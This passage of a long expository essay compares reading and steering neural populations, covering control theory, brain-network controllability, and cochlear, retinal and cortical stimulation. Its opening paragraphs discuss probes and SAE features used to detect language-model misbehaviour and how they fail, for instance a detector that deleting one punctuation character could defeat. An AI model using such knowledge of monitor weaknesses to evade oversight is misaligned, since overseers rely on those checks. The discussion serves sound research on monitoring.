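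Prediction alone is not enough when the link between the side effect and the behaviour breaks, which is most likely on inputs unlike the training data. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, an SAE feature that responded mainly to punctuation distinguished ChatGPT text from human writing with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so deleting one character could have defeated the detector. A plain probe for the same task also responded most strongly to punctuation.

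Tyagi and Heimersheim found a milder version of the problem when they tested their email probes on spam text messages. With one to ten positive examples, adding negative examples now raised the AUC by only 0.012 and slightly lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. Tyagi and Heimersheim warn that spam is a simple concept for a language model, and that detecting it successfully does not guarantee success with new and complex kinds of misbehaviour.

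A false-alarm rate of 1% is also high for rare events. If 100 of a million conversations involved misbehaviour, a probe that caught all 100 would flag about 10,000 harmless ones too, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. An operator could have people or a second model check every alarm, but could not tell how many cases the probe had missed if the model began to misbehave in a way absent from the training examples.

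## Why a readable state may not be controllable

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems such as aircraft, has separate tests for whether a system's state can be read and whether it can be steered. Premise 3 of the argument, that a push shared by many units moves what they carry, is nevertheless supposed to follow from premise 2, that a modest number of samples or sums recovers what they carry. The inference rests on the idea that if a few numbers describe what a population is doing, a few should be enough to change it.

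### Two tests for a linear system

The simplest useful model of a population has two equations:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

Here x(t) is the population state at step t. The matrix A describes how activity carries over from one step to the next, including how the units influence one another. The vector u(t) lists the inputs, such as the current through each electrode, and B gives how strongly each input drives each unit. The output y(t) is one or more weighted sums of the units' activity, with the weights in C. It represents the recording when the aim is to read the system, and the behaviour to be changed when the aim is to control it.

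A system is observable if the outputs over time, together with the known inputs, are enough to work out the state. With n units, the test is to stack C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹, and check that the stack has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are not weighted sums of one another. A system is controllable if the inputs can bring it from any state to any other in a finite time. For this, the matrix

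[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

must have rank n. Its columns are the directions in which a pulse has moved the state immediately, one step later, two steps later, and so on.

The tests mirror each other, but the first depends on C and the second on B. They are certain to agree only in special cases, such as when the electrodes record and drive the units with the same weights and the units influence each other symmetrically. Neither test accounts for redundancy. A population visits only some of its possible states, so an observer who sees part of a familiar pattern can infer the rest, whereas a controller has to produce the whole pattern.

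### Two cells and one electrode

Suppose two cells respond most strongly to opposite directions of movement. At rest, each fires 10 spikes per step. When a dot moves left, cell 1 rises to 14 and cell 2 falls to 6, and when it moves right, they do the reverse. Relative to rest, the two states are (4, −4) and (−4, 4). An observer can read the direction from either cell alone.

Now suppose an electrode between the cells adds the same amount, u, to both, so that B is (1, 1), and each cell's departure from rest halves at every step. AB is then (0.5, 0.5), which points the same way as B, so the rank is 1 instead of 2. The difference between the cells shows what goes wrong:

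x₁(t+1) − x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + u − 0.5x₂(t) − u = 0.5[x₁(t) − x₂(t)]

The input cancels out of the difference between the two cells, so that difference halves at each step whatever the experimenter does with the electrode. The difference is zero at rest, so no series of pulses can take the cells from there to (4, −4).

If the cells were copies that both rose to 14 for leftward movement, a single pulse of 4 to both would produce the leftward pattern. But copies and opposed pairs are equally redundant, with 1 bit of overlap each in the earlier comparison. An experimenter therefore can't tell from redundancy alone whether giving two cells the same pulse will work.

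The system becomes controllable if the cells decay at different rates. Suppose cell 1 keeps 0.5 of its departure from rest at each step and cell 2 keeps 0.4. Then AB is (0.5, 0.4) and the rank is 2. The experimenter can raise both cells, wait until they differ, and then lower both.

| Moment | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At rest | 0 | 0 |
| After a pulse of +80 | +80 | +80 |
| After one step of decay | +40 | +32 |
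| After a pulse of −36 | +4 | −4 |

To raise one cell by 4 spikes and lower the other by 4, the experimenter has to drive both to 90 spikes first. Engineers measure the effort as control energy, the sum of the squared inputs, which here is 80² + 36² = 7,696. Two separate electrodes could deliver +4 and −4 directly, with an energy of 32. Spreading the shared input over many steps lowers its energy to about 3,240 at best, still about a hundred times as much as with separate electrodes. If the cells kept 0.5 and 0.49, the two pulses would have to be 800 and −396, with an energy of almost 800,000. The rank test gives the same result in both cases because it checks only whether control is possible.

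### When only the output has to be reached

A defender of premise 3 can reply that nobody needs to reach an exact state. What matters is the movement or the percept, and because many states produce it, a controller can settle for whichever of them is easiest to reach. This is the best argument for coarse control, and engineers have a matching concept. A system is output controllable if the inputs can bring y, and not necessarily x, to any chosen value. The test is that

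[CB, CAB, …, CAⁿ⁻¹B]

has a rank equal to the number of outputs. For a population of 90 units that moves a cursor in two dimensions, the required rank falls from 90 to 2.

Suppose the two cells drive a muscle that responds to their total, and the experimenter wants to raise that total by 8. With equal decay rates, the full state is uncontrollable, but a single pulse of 4 takes the cells to (4, 4), which gives the desired total with a control energy of 16 (the pulse squared). The electrode can't produce (8, 0) or (6, 2), but this doesn't matter because they give the same total. To hold the total at 8, the experimenter would have to add a pulse of 2 at every later step. Otherwise it would fall to 4 at the next step.

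Output control can also help when the muscle responds to the difference between the cells. With decay rates of 0.5 and 0.4, the first pulse leaves the cells at (40, 32) after one step of decay, so the difference is already 8. The experimenter can skip the second pulse, which reduces the sum of the squared pulses from 7,696 to 6,400. With equal decay rates, CB and CAB are both zero, so the pulses cannot control the difference.

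The effect of a shared push therefore depends on how well it lines up with the weights that produce the behaviour. If 100 units all act on a muscle with a weight of +1, one extra spike in each changes the output by 100. If the weights are +1 or −1 at random, the typical change is about 10, and the experimenter can't predict its direction. A push ten times as strong might make up for the poor alignment, but it would also change whatever else those units influence. Steering a language model carries the same risk of side effects.

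### Complications in real tissue

Electrical stimulation mostly excites neurons, which rules out the negative pulse in the example. With only positive pulses, neither cell can fall below its resting rate, so no amount of stimulation can produce (4, −4). The electrode can still make cell 1 more active than cell 2, because cell 1 holds its activity for longer, but starting from rest it can't make cell 2 more active than cell 1. An experimenter could perhaps imitate leftward movement but not rightward movement. Retinal implants have a similar problem, since the eye's ON cells respond to light and its OFF cells respond to dark.

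Neurons also have thresholds. Suppose cell 1 fires at a current of 10 units and cell 2 at 15, and both receive the same current. A current of 8 fires neither, 12 fires cell 1, and 20 fires both, so no current fires cell 2 alone. Doubling the input also does not double the response, so a linear model's predictions can be badly wrong for strong pulses.

The calculation also requires accurate values of A and B. If cell 2 actually kept 0.45 of its activity per step instead of 0.4, the pulses of +80 and −36 would leave the cells at (4, 0), with only half the intended difference between them. An observer could read cell 1 without knowing either decay rate. Researchers can fit a decoder to recordings of natural activity, but to learn the effect of an input, they generally have to apply it and measure the result.

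Finally, the planned route may pass through states the network never reaches on its own, such as 90 spikes in both cells at once. A model fitted to ordinary activity is least reliable there. Even a push in an output-null direction can change the output later. Adding (10, −10) leaves the cells' total unchanged at first. But if the first cell keeps 0.5 of its activity at each step and the second keeps 0.4, the added activity becomes (5, −4) one step later, and the total is 1 higher than it would have been without the push.

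### Which patterns can a monkey produce?

A brain also has to control its own activity, and experiments with brain-computer interfaces show how freely it can do so. In 2014, Sadtler and colleagues changed the decoder that turned activity in a monkey's motor cortex into cursor movement. The monkeys could master some changes with patterns inside the ten dimensions that captured most of the shared activity, while other changes required patterns outside them. The monkeys learned the patterns inside much more easily. Using data from the same experiments, Hennig and colleagues report that activity could not readily leave its usual dimensions. The monkeys had only one day to learn each change.

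Researchers disagree about why activity has so few dimensions. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, a modelling study, gives two possible reasons: simple experimental tasks may not require more, or the circuit's wiring may not allow more. The difficulty of learning patterns outside the usual dimensions favours the wiring explanation. A simulated network in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* also made larger errors when a new decoder relied on patterns outside its usual dimensions. New decoders that relied on patterns within those dimensions did not disrupt the simulated network, but monkeys found them difficult at first.

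Hennig and colleagues also asked whether the brain freely uses the many patterns inside the ten dimensions that move a cursor identically, a question that bears directly on output control. Nobody knows exactly which patterns are equivalent for moving an arm, but with an interface the experimenters know because they define the decoder. Three macaques steered a cursor towards eight targets, first with an intuitive decoder for 200 to 400 trials and then with a second decoder for 400 to 600.

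The researchers then compared six hypotheses about how activity under the second decoder would be distributed along the eight output-null dimensions, which did not affect the cursor. An error of 0% meant that the predicted and observed distributions matched perfectly, and 100% that they did not overlap.

| Hypothesis about output-null activity | Average error |
|---|---|
| The brain uses the fewest spikes that will move the cursor as required | 73.2% |
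| All physically possible values are equally likely | 56.6% |
| Activity stays as close as possible to a fixed baseline | 30.9% |
| Activity varies as it did under the first decoder, whatever the cursor is doing | 23.8% |
| The monkey reuses its old pattern for each direction and corrects only what affects the cursor | 17.4% |
| Output-null activity keeps its old relationship to the activity that moves the cursor | 13.4% |

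The last hypothesis was the most accurate in 41 of 42 sessions. Because the data were limited, even a perfect hypothesis would have had an error of about 7%, and this one's error was not much higher. Activity that didn't affect the cursor was thus still tied to activity that did. When a dimension stopped affecting the cursor, the variation along it hardly changed, although the monkey could now have let it vary more without affecting the cursor.

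In their reply to the journal's reviewers, Hennig and colleagues said the number of dimensions a population can control independently may be even lower than the number it occupies. If so, an observer who counts ten dimensions in a recording will overestimate how many the animal can control independently. The reviewers suggested that the coupling could come from the circuit's own dynamics, because the easiest way to move the state in a useful direction might also move it a long way in an output-null direction. Hennig and colleagues agreed that this was possible but could not test it without recording from the areas that drive the motor cortex.

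These results don't rule out coarse control by an outside device. Electrodes can force neurons into patterns that the animal would not produce, and Hennig and colleagues think weeks of practice might loosen the coupling they saw after an hour or two. But a working circuit has less of the freedom that makes output control attractive in theory, where eight of ten dimensions are left to vary. If the circuit's dynamics link the dimensions, a push along one will soon affect others.

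O'Shea and colleagues tested the effect of outside input more directly in a 2022 preprint, by stimulating the motor cortex of reaching monkeys with light or electric current. They concluded that stimulation altered a reach only to the extent that it moved the population state within the few dimensions the cortex was using for the task. This supports premise 3 in one way, since a controller would have to get only those dimensions right. It also means that strong stimulation can have little effect on the reach if it mostly moves the state along other dimensions.

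### Can one region control the whole brain?

The most ambitious claim about coarse control concerns whole brain regions. In *Controllability of structural brain networks*, Gu, Pasqualetti and colleagues (2015) scanned eight adults to estimate the nerve fibres linking 234 regions, and used the strengths of these links as the matrix A in a linear model. They asked whether input to a single region could bring the whole network to any state.

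To measure how hard this would be, they calculated the controllability Gramian, which adds up the effects of a pulse over all later steps:

W = BBᵀ + ABBᵀAᵀ + A²BBᵀ(A²)ᵀ + …

The network is controllable if the smallest eigenvalue of its controllability Gramian, λ, is above zero. The energy needed to reach a state of length 1 in the hardest direction is then 1/λ. For the two cells with decay rates of 0.5 and 0.4, λ is about 0.0099, so the energy is about 101. If the rates are equal, λ is zero and the network is not controllable.

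For the brain networks, Gu and colleagues found an average λ of 2.5 × 10⁻²³. They concluded that the brain is theoretically controllable from a single region but extremely hard to control that way in practice. The corresponding energy is about 4 × 10²², so a single pulse would have to be roughly 200 billion times as large as the intended change.

Tu, Rocha and colleagues (2017), in *Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability*, disputed even the theoretical claim. They argued that λ could not be distinguished from zero, because its standard deviation was 4.8 × 10⁻²³, nearly twice its average. Computers normally store about 16 significant digits, and the largest eigenvalues were at least 1, so rounding errors alone could produce numbers this small. When Tu and colleagues applied the method to four other sets of brain scans, they had to drive 16% to 28% of the regions before the network passed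 the test.

Pasqualetti and other defenders of the original work replied that such numerical tests are unreliable, and pointed to a different mathematical method that does show control from one region. In *Brain Controllability* (2019), Suweis, Tu and colleagues answered that the new method had covered only a particular region in a particular network. They added that they had never meant to prove control from one region impossible, only that nobody had properly justified the claim that it is possible.

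The two sides also disagree about which regions make the best controllers. Gu and colleagues scored each region on average controllability (its ability to move the brain to many easily reached states) and modal controllability (its ability to move the brain to states that are hard to reach). The first score had a correlation of 0.91 with the total strength of a region's connections, and the second had a correlation of −0.99. Tu and colleagues found the same relationships after randomly rewiring the networks, which suggests that the scores measure little beyond how well connected a region is. The defenders reported that real and random networks do differ, but Suweis and colleagues traced this to how each group had assigned strengths to the random connections. Researchers still use these scores, for example in a 2026 study of metabolic syndrome and brain ageing, but the scores are calculated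 from wiring and don't show that anyone has steered a brain.

Both sides of the theoretical dispute largely agree that driving one region can't practically bring the brain to an arbitrary state, and this matters more for premise 3 than the dispute itself. Suweis and colleagues add that the linear model holds only for small departures from rest, so the enormous inputs it calls for would take the brain far outside the range where the model's predictions are valid. *Mind Control as a Guide for the Mind* (2016) proposes the more modest aim of trying to "guide" the brain towards desirable states by working with its natural dynamics.

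Manjunatha, Baron and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling target brain regions by optimal selection of input nodes*, pursue another modest aim, a form of output control in which only chosen regions have to reach a target. The group includes two of the critics, Maurizio Corbetta and Samir Suweis. They divided each brain into 74 regions and fitted linear models to resting scans of 76 people, allowing influences between regions to be one-way and inhibitory. Controlling the whole brain required an energy above 10¹² unless they drove at least about 15% of the regions. Spread over 100 time steps, that energy means an input about 100,000 times as large as the starting and final states.

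They also considered the purest version of premise 3, a single input applied equally to all 74 regions. Such an input can control the network in theory, but the smallest eigenvalue was around 10⁻¹³, so they concluded that it was not usable in practice.

The energy needed grew exponentially with the number of randomly chosen regions to be controlled, so restricting the goal helped a great deal. Controlling one region by driving another was the most feasible case. This took less energy when the connections were strong, whether excitatory or inhibitory, and indirect routes counted as well as direct ones. Manjunatha and colleagues did not stimulate anyone, so these results are predictions from a model.

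Their results also show why reading brain activity well may not help someone choose where to intervene. The correlation between two regions' activity is easy to measure and useful for predicting one region from the other, but it was only weakly related to the energy needed to control one through the other (−0.16 on average). The model's estimate of one region's total influence on another was much more closely related to that energy (about 0.7 in magnitude). That influence also has to be estimated for each person, because the fitted connections of two people had an average correlation of only 0.49, and the regions best suited to driving others varied more between people than the regions that were easiest to drive.

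## Stimulating nervous tissue coarsely and cell by cell

Doctors treat deafness, Parkinson's disease and one form of blindness by passing current through patches of nervous tissue, with little control over which cells respond. These treatments and experiments on animals test premise 3, that applying the same push to many units changes the information they carry. How well coarse stimulation works depends heavily on whether neighboring cells do similar jobs, which is a separate question from how much information they share.

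### Cochlear implants and the ear's frequency map

The cochlea, the spiral part of the inner ear, is about 35 mm long and arranged by pitch. High notes vibrate the end nearest the middle ear most, and low notes the far end. About 3,500 inner hair cells along the spiral turn the vibration into signals, which some 30,000 nerve fibres carry to the brain. Most severe deafness results from the loss of hair cells, but many of the nerve fibres usually survive.

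A cochlear implant bypasses the hair cells and stimulates the auditory nerve fibres directly. The surgeon threads a strip of 12 to 22 electrodes into the cochlea. A processor behind the ear splits sound into frequency bands, measures the loudness of each band many times a second, and sends pulses of matching strength to the electrode at that band's place along the cochlea. With 22 electrodes, each stands in for about 160 hair cells and serves about 1,400 fibres.

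Driving so many fibres together does little harm, because the fibres beside one electrode carry nearly the same frequencies and all fire more when those frequencies get louder. They resemble the copies in the earlier control example, which a single pulse could set correctly, so the designer needs to know where the fibres lie but not what each one does.

Listeners also need few frequency bands to understand speech. In 1995, Shannon and colleagues split recorded speech into bands and replaced the sound in each with noise that rose and fell in loudness with the original. Listeners with normal hearing understood simple sentences almost perfectly with three or four bands. This tolerance comes from redundancy in speech, not in the nerve, since a listener can often work out a blurred word from the rest of the sentence.

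Implant users do better with sentences than with isolated words, probably for the same reason. *Cochlear implantation in patients with inner ear schwannomas* cites a large review in which users recognised an average of 54% of single-syllable words and 74% of sentences in quiet. *State-of-the-Art on the Impact of Bimodal Acoustic Stimulation on Speech Perception* summarises a study of 100 adults who had understood speech poorly even with well-fitted hearing aids. A year after surgery, their scores were 51 percentage points higher for single words and 32 points higher for sentences in noise. The share who had improved on single words rose from 84% at three months to 97% at twelve, which suggests that users need time to learn the new signal.

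Background noise still makes speech harder for cochlear implant users to understand. In *Results of Cochlear Implantation in Patients with Congenital Rubell*, 38 users recognised 59.1% of words in quiet but only 42.5% with background noise 10 decibels softer than the speech. Individual scores in quiet ranged from 10% to 90%. In *The impact of spectral and temporal processing on speech recognition in children*, children understood 83% of sentence material when speech was 5 decibels louder than the noise, and 68% when the two were equally loud.

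In 2001, Friesen and colleagues found that cochlear implant users' speech recognition stopped improving at about eight electrodes, whereas people with normal hearing who listened to a simulation kept improving up to about 20 bands. Current spreads through the fluid of the cochlea, so neighbouring electrodes stimulate many of the same nerve fibres. An implant with 22 electrodes may therefore provide only about eight separate inputs.

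Music requires much finer control of pitch than speech does. Human hearing covers about ten octaves, so an octave occupies roughly 3.5 mm of the cochlea on average. A semitone, the step between adjacent piano keys, occupies about 0.3 mm, which is less than the distance between two electrodes. Most processors also discard the fine timing of the sound wave, which normal listeners use as a second cue to pitch. Many users can follow a rhythm but struggle to recognise a tune without its words.

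### Deep brain stimulation

In Parkinson's disease, the loss of dopamine-producing cells makes activity in the brain's movement circuits abnormal, often with strong rhythms of about 13 to 30 cycles per second. Surgeons can place an electrode deep in the brain, usually in a small structure called the subthalamic nucleus, and connect it to a device in the chest that sends about 130 pulses per second. Tremor, stiffness and slowness often improve while the device is on and return when it is off. Researchers disagree about how the pulses work, but a leading explanation is that they disrupt the abnormal rhythms.

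Deep brain stimulation weakens the abnormal rhythm, and the brain's own circuits then produce whatever movement the patient chooses, such as picking up a cup. The pulses don't specify the movement. A vast number of population states would count as success, so this is an easier target than even the output control that engineers study. Deep brain stimulation therefore supports premise 3 for correcting a faulty state, but it isn't evidence that coarse stimulation can deliver chosen content. Location still matters, because current that reaches neighbouring fibres can cause tingling, muscle contractions or slurred speech.

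### Mixed cell types in the retina

The retina also has a map, because neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in a scene. However, its output neurons, the ganglion cells, come in more than 20 intermixed types that send distinct signals to different parts of the brain (Vasireddy, Vilkhu and colleagues, 2026, *Leveraging current steering and the biophysics of spike generation*). ON cells signal "brighter" and OFF cells signal "darker", so an electrode that drives both together sends the brain conflicting signals about the same spot.

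The Argus II, an implant that European regulators approved in 2011, worked in this coarse way. It had 60 electrodes, each 200 micrometres (µm) wide, on the side of the retina where the ganglion cells lie. *Visual Neurorestoration* cites a trial with 30 users, of whom 96% improved at locating an object, 57% at judging the direction of movement and 23% at telling which way stripes ran. The best reported acuity was about 20/1,260 (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025, *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*), which means seeing from 20 feet what someone with normal sight can see from 1,260 feet.

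Holz and colleagues attribute the poor result partly to the wide spacing of the electrodes and partly to the wiring of the eye. The ganglion cells' fibres run across the surface of the retina to the optic nerve, so an electrode also excites fibres from distant cells, and the user sees light in the wrong places. Da Cruz and colleagues reported in 2013 that some Argus II users could read large letters and short words. Frank Brodie, a medical director at Science Corporation, which makes the rival PRIMA implant, was therefore too harsh when he told Retinal Physician that Argus II users could not distinguish letters of any size.

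### Steering current to one cell

One remedy is to stimulate each ganglion cell separately, which is difficult when the cells are packed more closely than the electrodes. Vasireddy and colleagues used current steering, in which several electrodes act together to stimulate one cell preferentially.

Suppose electrode 1 delivers a current x₁ and electrode 2 delivers a current x₂, and the two currents affect cells A and B by different amounts. Each cell fires when the currents' total effect on it reaches 10.

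| x₁ | x₂ | Effect on A (5x₁ + x₂) | Effect on B (6x₁ + 4x₂) | Cells that fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 12 | Both |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 12 | B only |
| 3 | −3 | 12 | 6 | A only |

Positive current through either electrode alone always makes B fire before A. The combination in the last row fires A alone because the negative current suppresses B much more than A. This example leaves out that strong negative currents can also make real cells fire. Steering works because the operator can adjust the two currents separately and knows how each affects each cell.

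Vasireddy and colleagues placed isolated retinas from macaques and humans on a grid of 512 electrodes, 30 µm apart. They sent brief pulses through three neighbouring electrodes, varied the three currents independently, and repeated each combination 20 times to estimate how often each cell fired. They then scored how well a combination singled out its target:

selectivity = p(target) × [1 − p(other)]

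Here p(target) is the probability that the target cell fires, and p(other) is the probability that the most responsive other cell fires. If the target fires 70% of the time and the other cell 30%, the selectivity is 0.7 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.49. One OFF cell from a macaque's central retina scored at most 0.21 with single electrodes but 0.61 with three.

Of the 65 cells in the test, 22 scored above 0.5 with single electrodes and 37 with three electrodes. The other 28 stayed below 0.5, though the experimenters had time to try only 22 groups of electrodes. The 0.5 threshold was lenient, because a cell that fired 71% of the time while its neighbour fired 29% would just have reached it.

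The currents did not always add up as simply as in the example. They nearly did for electrodes close to the cell body, but along the cell's fibre a spike could start at any of several places. The cell fires if at least one of these sites does, so with m sites whose separate probabilities are p₁ to pₘ,

p(cell fires) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ)

Two sites with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 give a combined probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. This model predicted cells' responses to combinations of currents better than a single-site model did.

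Vasireddy and colleagues could only simulate how much such precision would improve a person's sight. They reconstructed images from the spikes that stimulation would produce. The reconstructions improved as average selectivity rose from 0.2 to 0.6, and improved faster between 0.6 and 1. If the simulation is right, fairly selective stimulation still loses a lot of what the cells could convey.

This precision also requires extensive calibration. To find selective currents for just three cells and one group of electrodes, the researchers needed about 10,000 test pulses with an efficient search and about 15,000 with a random one. They also had to sort the spikes of every nearby cell to learn which ones had fired, so they could not stimulate single cells selectively without measuring single cells. No one has yet used such a system to see.

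### The PRIMA trial

PRIMA stimulates a different layer of the retina. Light-sensitive photoreceptors normally pass their signals to bipolar cells, which pass them on to the ganglion cells. In the advanced form of age-related macular degeneration that PRIMA treats, the photoreceptors in the centre of the retina die while most of the other cells survive. A surgeon slides a chip 2 mm square under the damaged area. The chip has 378 pixels, each 100 µm wide. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and a projector beams the picture onto the chip in near-infrared light. Each pixel turns the light into pulses of current that mainly stimulate bipolar cells.

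Surgeons implanted PRIMA in 38 people with an average age of 79. A year later, Holz and colleagues assessed 32 of them; three had died, one had withdrawn and two were unavailable. Twenty-six of the 32 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before, which was the trial's threshold for a meaningful gain. The average gain was 25.5 letters, or about five lines, and the largest was 59. At home, 27 people could use the implant to read letters, numbers or words.

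The trial had no comparison group. Scientific American's *Retinal Implant Allows People with Blindness to Read Again in Small Trial* quotes an anonymous researcher who was concerned that intensive training and excitement about the device could have improved the scores. The researcher would have preferred a randomised trial in which some people got the glasses and the training but no implant. Science Corporation also designed the trial and analysed the data. Participants' scores without the glasses did not change, so they had not simply become better at reading charts, but practice with the glasses could still have improved their scores.

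Magnification also contributed heavily to the result. Participants could enlarge the camera's picture up to twelvefold. When the researchers projected shapes straight onto the implant, without the camera or zoom, average acuity was 20/417. That is about as sharp as the participants' remaining side vision, so most of the improvement over their earlier scores must have come from zoom and contrast settings. Even so, PRIMA might be better than an ordinary magnifier, because it enlarges only the central picture and leaves side vision unchanged. Holz and colleagues cite an average gain of about 12 letters for other magnifying aids, but nobody has compared them with PRIMA in the same trial.

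The figure of 20/417 matches the limit set by the size of the pixels. *Simulation of prosthetic vision with the PRIMA system* (Kochnev Goldstein, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate this limit. One degree of the visual field covers 288 µm of retina, and a person with 20/20 vision can make out 30 pairs of light and dark stripes per degree. Each pair needs at least two pixels, so 20/20 vision would require pixels 288/(30 × 2) = 4.8 µm wide. PRIMA's pixels are about 20.8 times as wide, so the limit is 20/(20 × 20.8), or roughly 20/417. If driving many cells with each pixel had badly scrambled the signal, acuity should have fallen short of this limit. For the shapes of large letters, coarse stimulation evidently worked as well as pixels of that size allow.

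PRIMA's benefits in daily life are less clear. A questionnaire about the effects of poor vision showed no change, although the trial was too small to detect one reliably. Half the participants had at least one serious adverse event, mostly within two months of surgery. According to *Science Corp. Announces European Commercial Launch of PRIMA* (2026), doctors may now use the implant in 30 European countries, and the company is seeking approval in the United States.

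### What surviving circuits can sort out

PRIMA could work despite its coarse pixels partly because the retina processes the signal after the implant delivers it. Ho, Shmakov and Palanker (2020), in *Decoding network-mediated retinal response to electrical stimulation*, examined recordings from rat retinas with a similar implant and found both ON and OFF responses. They suggest that the current excites rod bipolar cells, which normally serve vision in dim light. These cells feed both pathways through amacrine cells, which excite the ON pathway and inhibit the OFF pathway. This wiring can thus turn one stimulus into two opposite signals, which the shared electrode in the earlier two-cell example could not produce.

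This sorting is far from complete. Carleton and Oesch (2026) write in *Inhibitory Circuits Can Restore OFF Pathway Responses in Retinal Prostheses* that implant users perceive bright objects but not dark features. To find out why, they stimulated retinas from mice with inherited blindness and recorded from one ganglion cell at a time. Ten rapid pulses made all 29 ON cells respond correctly. Of 43 OFF cells, 27 fired during or just after the pulses, as ON cells should, and only 12 gave the delayed burst expected of an OFF cell.

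The OFF cells that responded correctly belonged to a single subtype. Amacrine cells inhibited them during the pulses, and when the inhibition stopped, the OFF cells rebounded and fired, much as they do when a light goes out. Carleton and Oesch hope that better-chosen pulses could exploit this effect. If so, an implant could restore some signals for darkness without aiming at single cells, but only in cells with the right connections.

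PRIMA users' descriptions also suggest that the vision is useful but limited. Kochnev Goldstein and colleagues report that users see smooth white lines instead of separate dots and can distinguish at most seven levels of contrast. Three users who looked at faces described them as blurred or "cloud white", though they could partly make out the outline, hair and nose.

Users are also slow to identify letters, taking about four seconds for each in the first PRIMA trial, whereas people with normal sight need less than half a second. Ho and colleagues looked for an explanation in their rat recordings. In healthy retinas, only 23% to 32% of the cells that lay over the implant and responded to light also responded to current. In damaged retinas, the responses resembled natural ones with 78% of the spikes replaced by randomly timed ones. Yet this irregularity caused few errors when they tried to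 identify images from the whole group of cells. The number of responding cells mattered much more, and showing the same image repeatedly made up for the cells that did not respond. The population was redundant enough to tolerate noisy cells, but a user may have to wait for several repetitions to get enough information.

### Spots of light from the visual cortex

A brain implant could help people whose eyes or optic nerves are beyond repair. The primary visual cortex, V1, contains a map of the visual field, and stimulating a point on it produces a spot of light called a phosphene. One person quoted in the review *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) described a phosphene as "like a star in the sky". A phosphene appears at the place in the visual field that corresponds to the stimulated point, and it moves when the person's eyes move. Fine electrodes inside the cortex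 need 10 to 100 times less current than electrodes on its surface but produce similar phosphenes.

The map lets the operator choose where a phosphene appears without knowing anything about single cells. However, several phosphenes do not automatically combine into a shape. In 2020, Beauchamp and colleagues reported that people rarely recognised a letter when the electrodes along its outline were active together. When the researchers stimulated the electrodes one after another, as if tracing the letter on someone's palm, participants could identify it, even though the stimulation was still coarse.

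More complex images are harder to evoke. In a study Cicmil and Krug describe, stimulating two thirds of the sites in areas of the human brain that respond strongly to faces either made the person see something face-like or temporarily prevented them from naming familiar faces. In another study, stimulating a face area produced only a simple phosphene or nothing at all. The colours people see have sometimes matched more closely what the stimulated site responds to. One patient reported a "blue, purple colour" when researchers stimulated a site that, in later recordings, responded most strongly to blue-purple images.

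### When neighbouring neurons share a preference

The cortex also maps features other than position. In the monkey's middle temporal area, MT, neurons that respond most strongly to the same direction of movement lie together in columns. In 1990, Salzman and colleagues had monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots was moving when many of the dots moved at random. Applying a small current to one column made the monkeys more likely to choose that column's direction. The experimenters thus influenced the monkeys' judgements without identifying individual neurons or stimulating them separately.

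However, a column can serve more than one purpose, which affects what stimulation does. *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* describes a similar experiment at 102 sites in three monkeys. How much the current influenced judgements of direction depended on how strongly the neurons at the site were also tuned to depth, even though the monkeys did not have to judge depth. *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions* reports that stimulation in the same area can affect which way an ambiguous cylinder seems to turn, a judgement that requires combining motion and depth.

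These are the strongest results for premise 3 in the cortex, but they concern a choice between two answers about an image that the monkey was already watching. Biasing such a choice is much easier than creating a visual scene. The experimenters didn't have to resolve single neurons, but they did have to measure what the neurons around each electrode responded to most strongly before they could predict the effect of stimulation.

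In *Integration of cortical population signals for visual perception* (2019), Andrei, Pojoga and colleagues tested whether extra spikes help perception regardless of which neurons produce them. They made neurons in V1 of two macaques sensitive to light and shone a laser on a patch about 0.2 mm across. In monkeys, V1 neurons that prefer similar orientations lie close together, so the patch had an overall preferred orientation. The monkeys had to report whether a faint striped pattern was present, whatever its orientation.

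When the stripes were within 45 degrees of the patch's preferred orientation, the laser raised detection of the two faintest patterns by about 10 and 8 percentage points. When the difference was greater, the laser had no significant effect, even though it increased the neurons' firing by about the same amount. The number of added spikes alone therefore did not predict the benefit. Since orientation did not matter for the task, the best strategy would have been to use all the spikes, but the monkeys' brains apparently combined only those from neurons with similar preferences.

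### Detecting a stimulus and receiving chosen content

Some experiments show that animals can notice a tiny disturbance in the cortex. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* (2020), Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues trained mice to lick a spout for a reward when they detected artificial activity in the part of the cortex that serves the whiskers. The mice first learned with diffuse light that activated many neurons. The researchers then used laser beams to stimulate 200 chosen neurons, and later groups as small as five. Only about half of the targeted neurons responded on average, so the researchers counted those that did from images of the cells' activity.

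They estimated from six mice that the animals began to detect the stimulation at about 14 active neurons and performed close to their maximum at about 37. The lower figure is the point where the response curve had risen by a tenth of its full height, so the mice still missed most stimuli of that size.

An earlier study by Huber and colleagues put the threshold at about 60 neurons under diffuse light, about four times the number Dalgleish and colleagues needed when they chose the cells. The two studies are only loosely comparable, so choosing the cells may not make stimulation four times as efficient. Dalgleish and colleagues made each neuron fire about ten spikes, twice as many as in the earlier study, and their neurons were closer together. In total spikes, the threshold was about 140 in their study and 300 in the earlier one. Huber and colleagues also had to estimate the number of active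 neurons afterwards from brain tissue, with a large margin of error.

Dalgleish and colleagues cite experiments in which animals sometimes reported strong stimulation of a single neuron. Many of the cells had no effect, however, and the most effective ones were mainly fast-firing cells that probably inhibit their neighbours. A few cells can matter because their activity spreads. In one study, strongly stimulating a single excitatory neuron activated about 2% of the excitatory neurons nearby and about 30% of the inhibitory ones.

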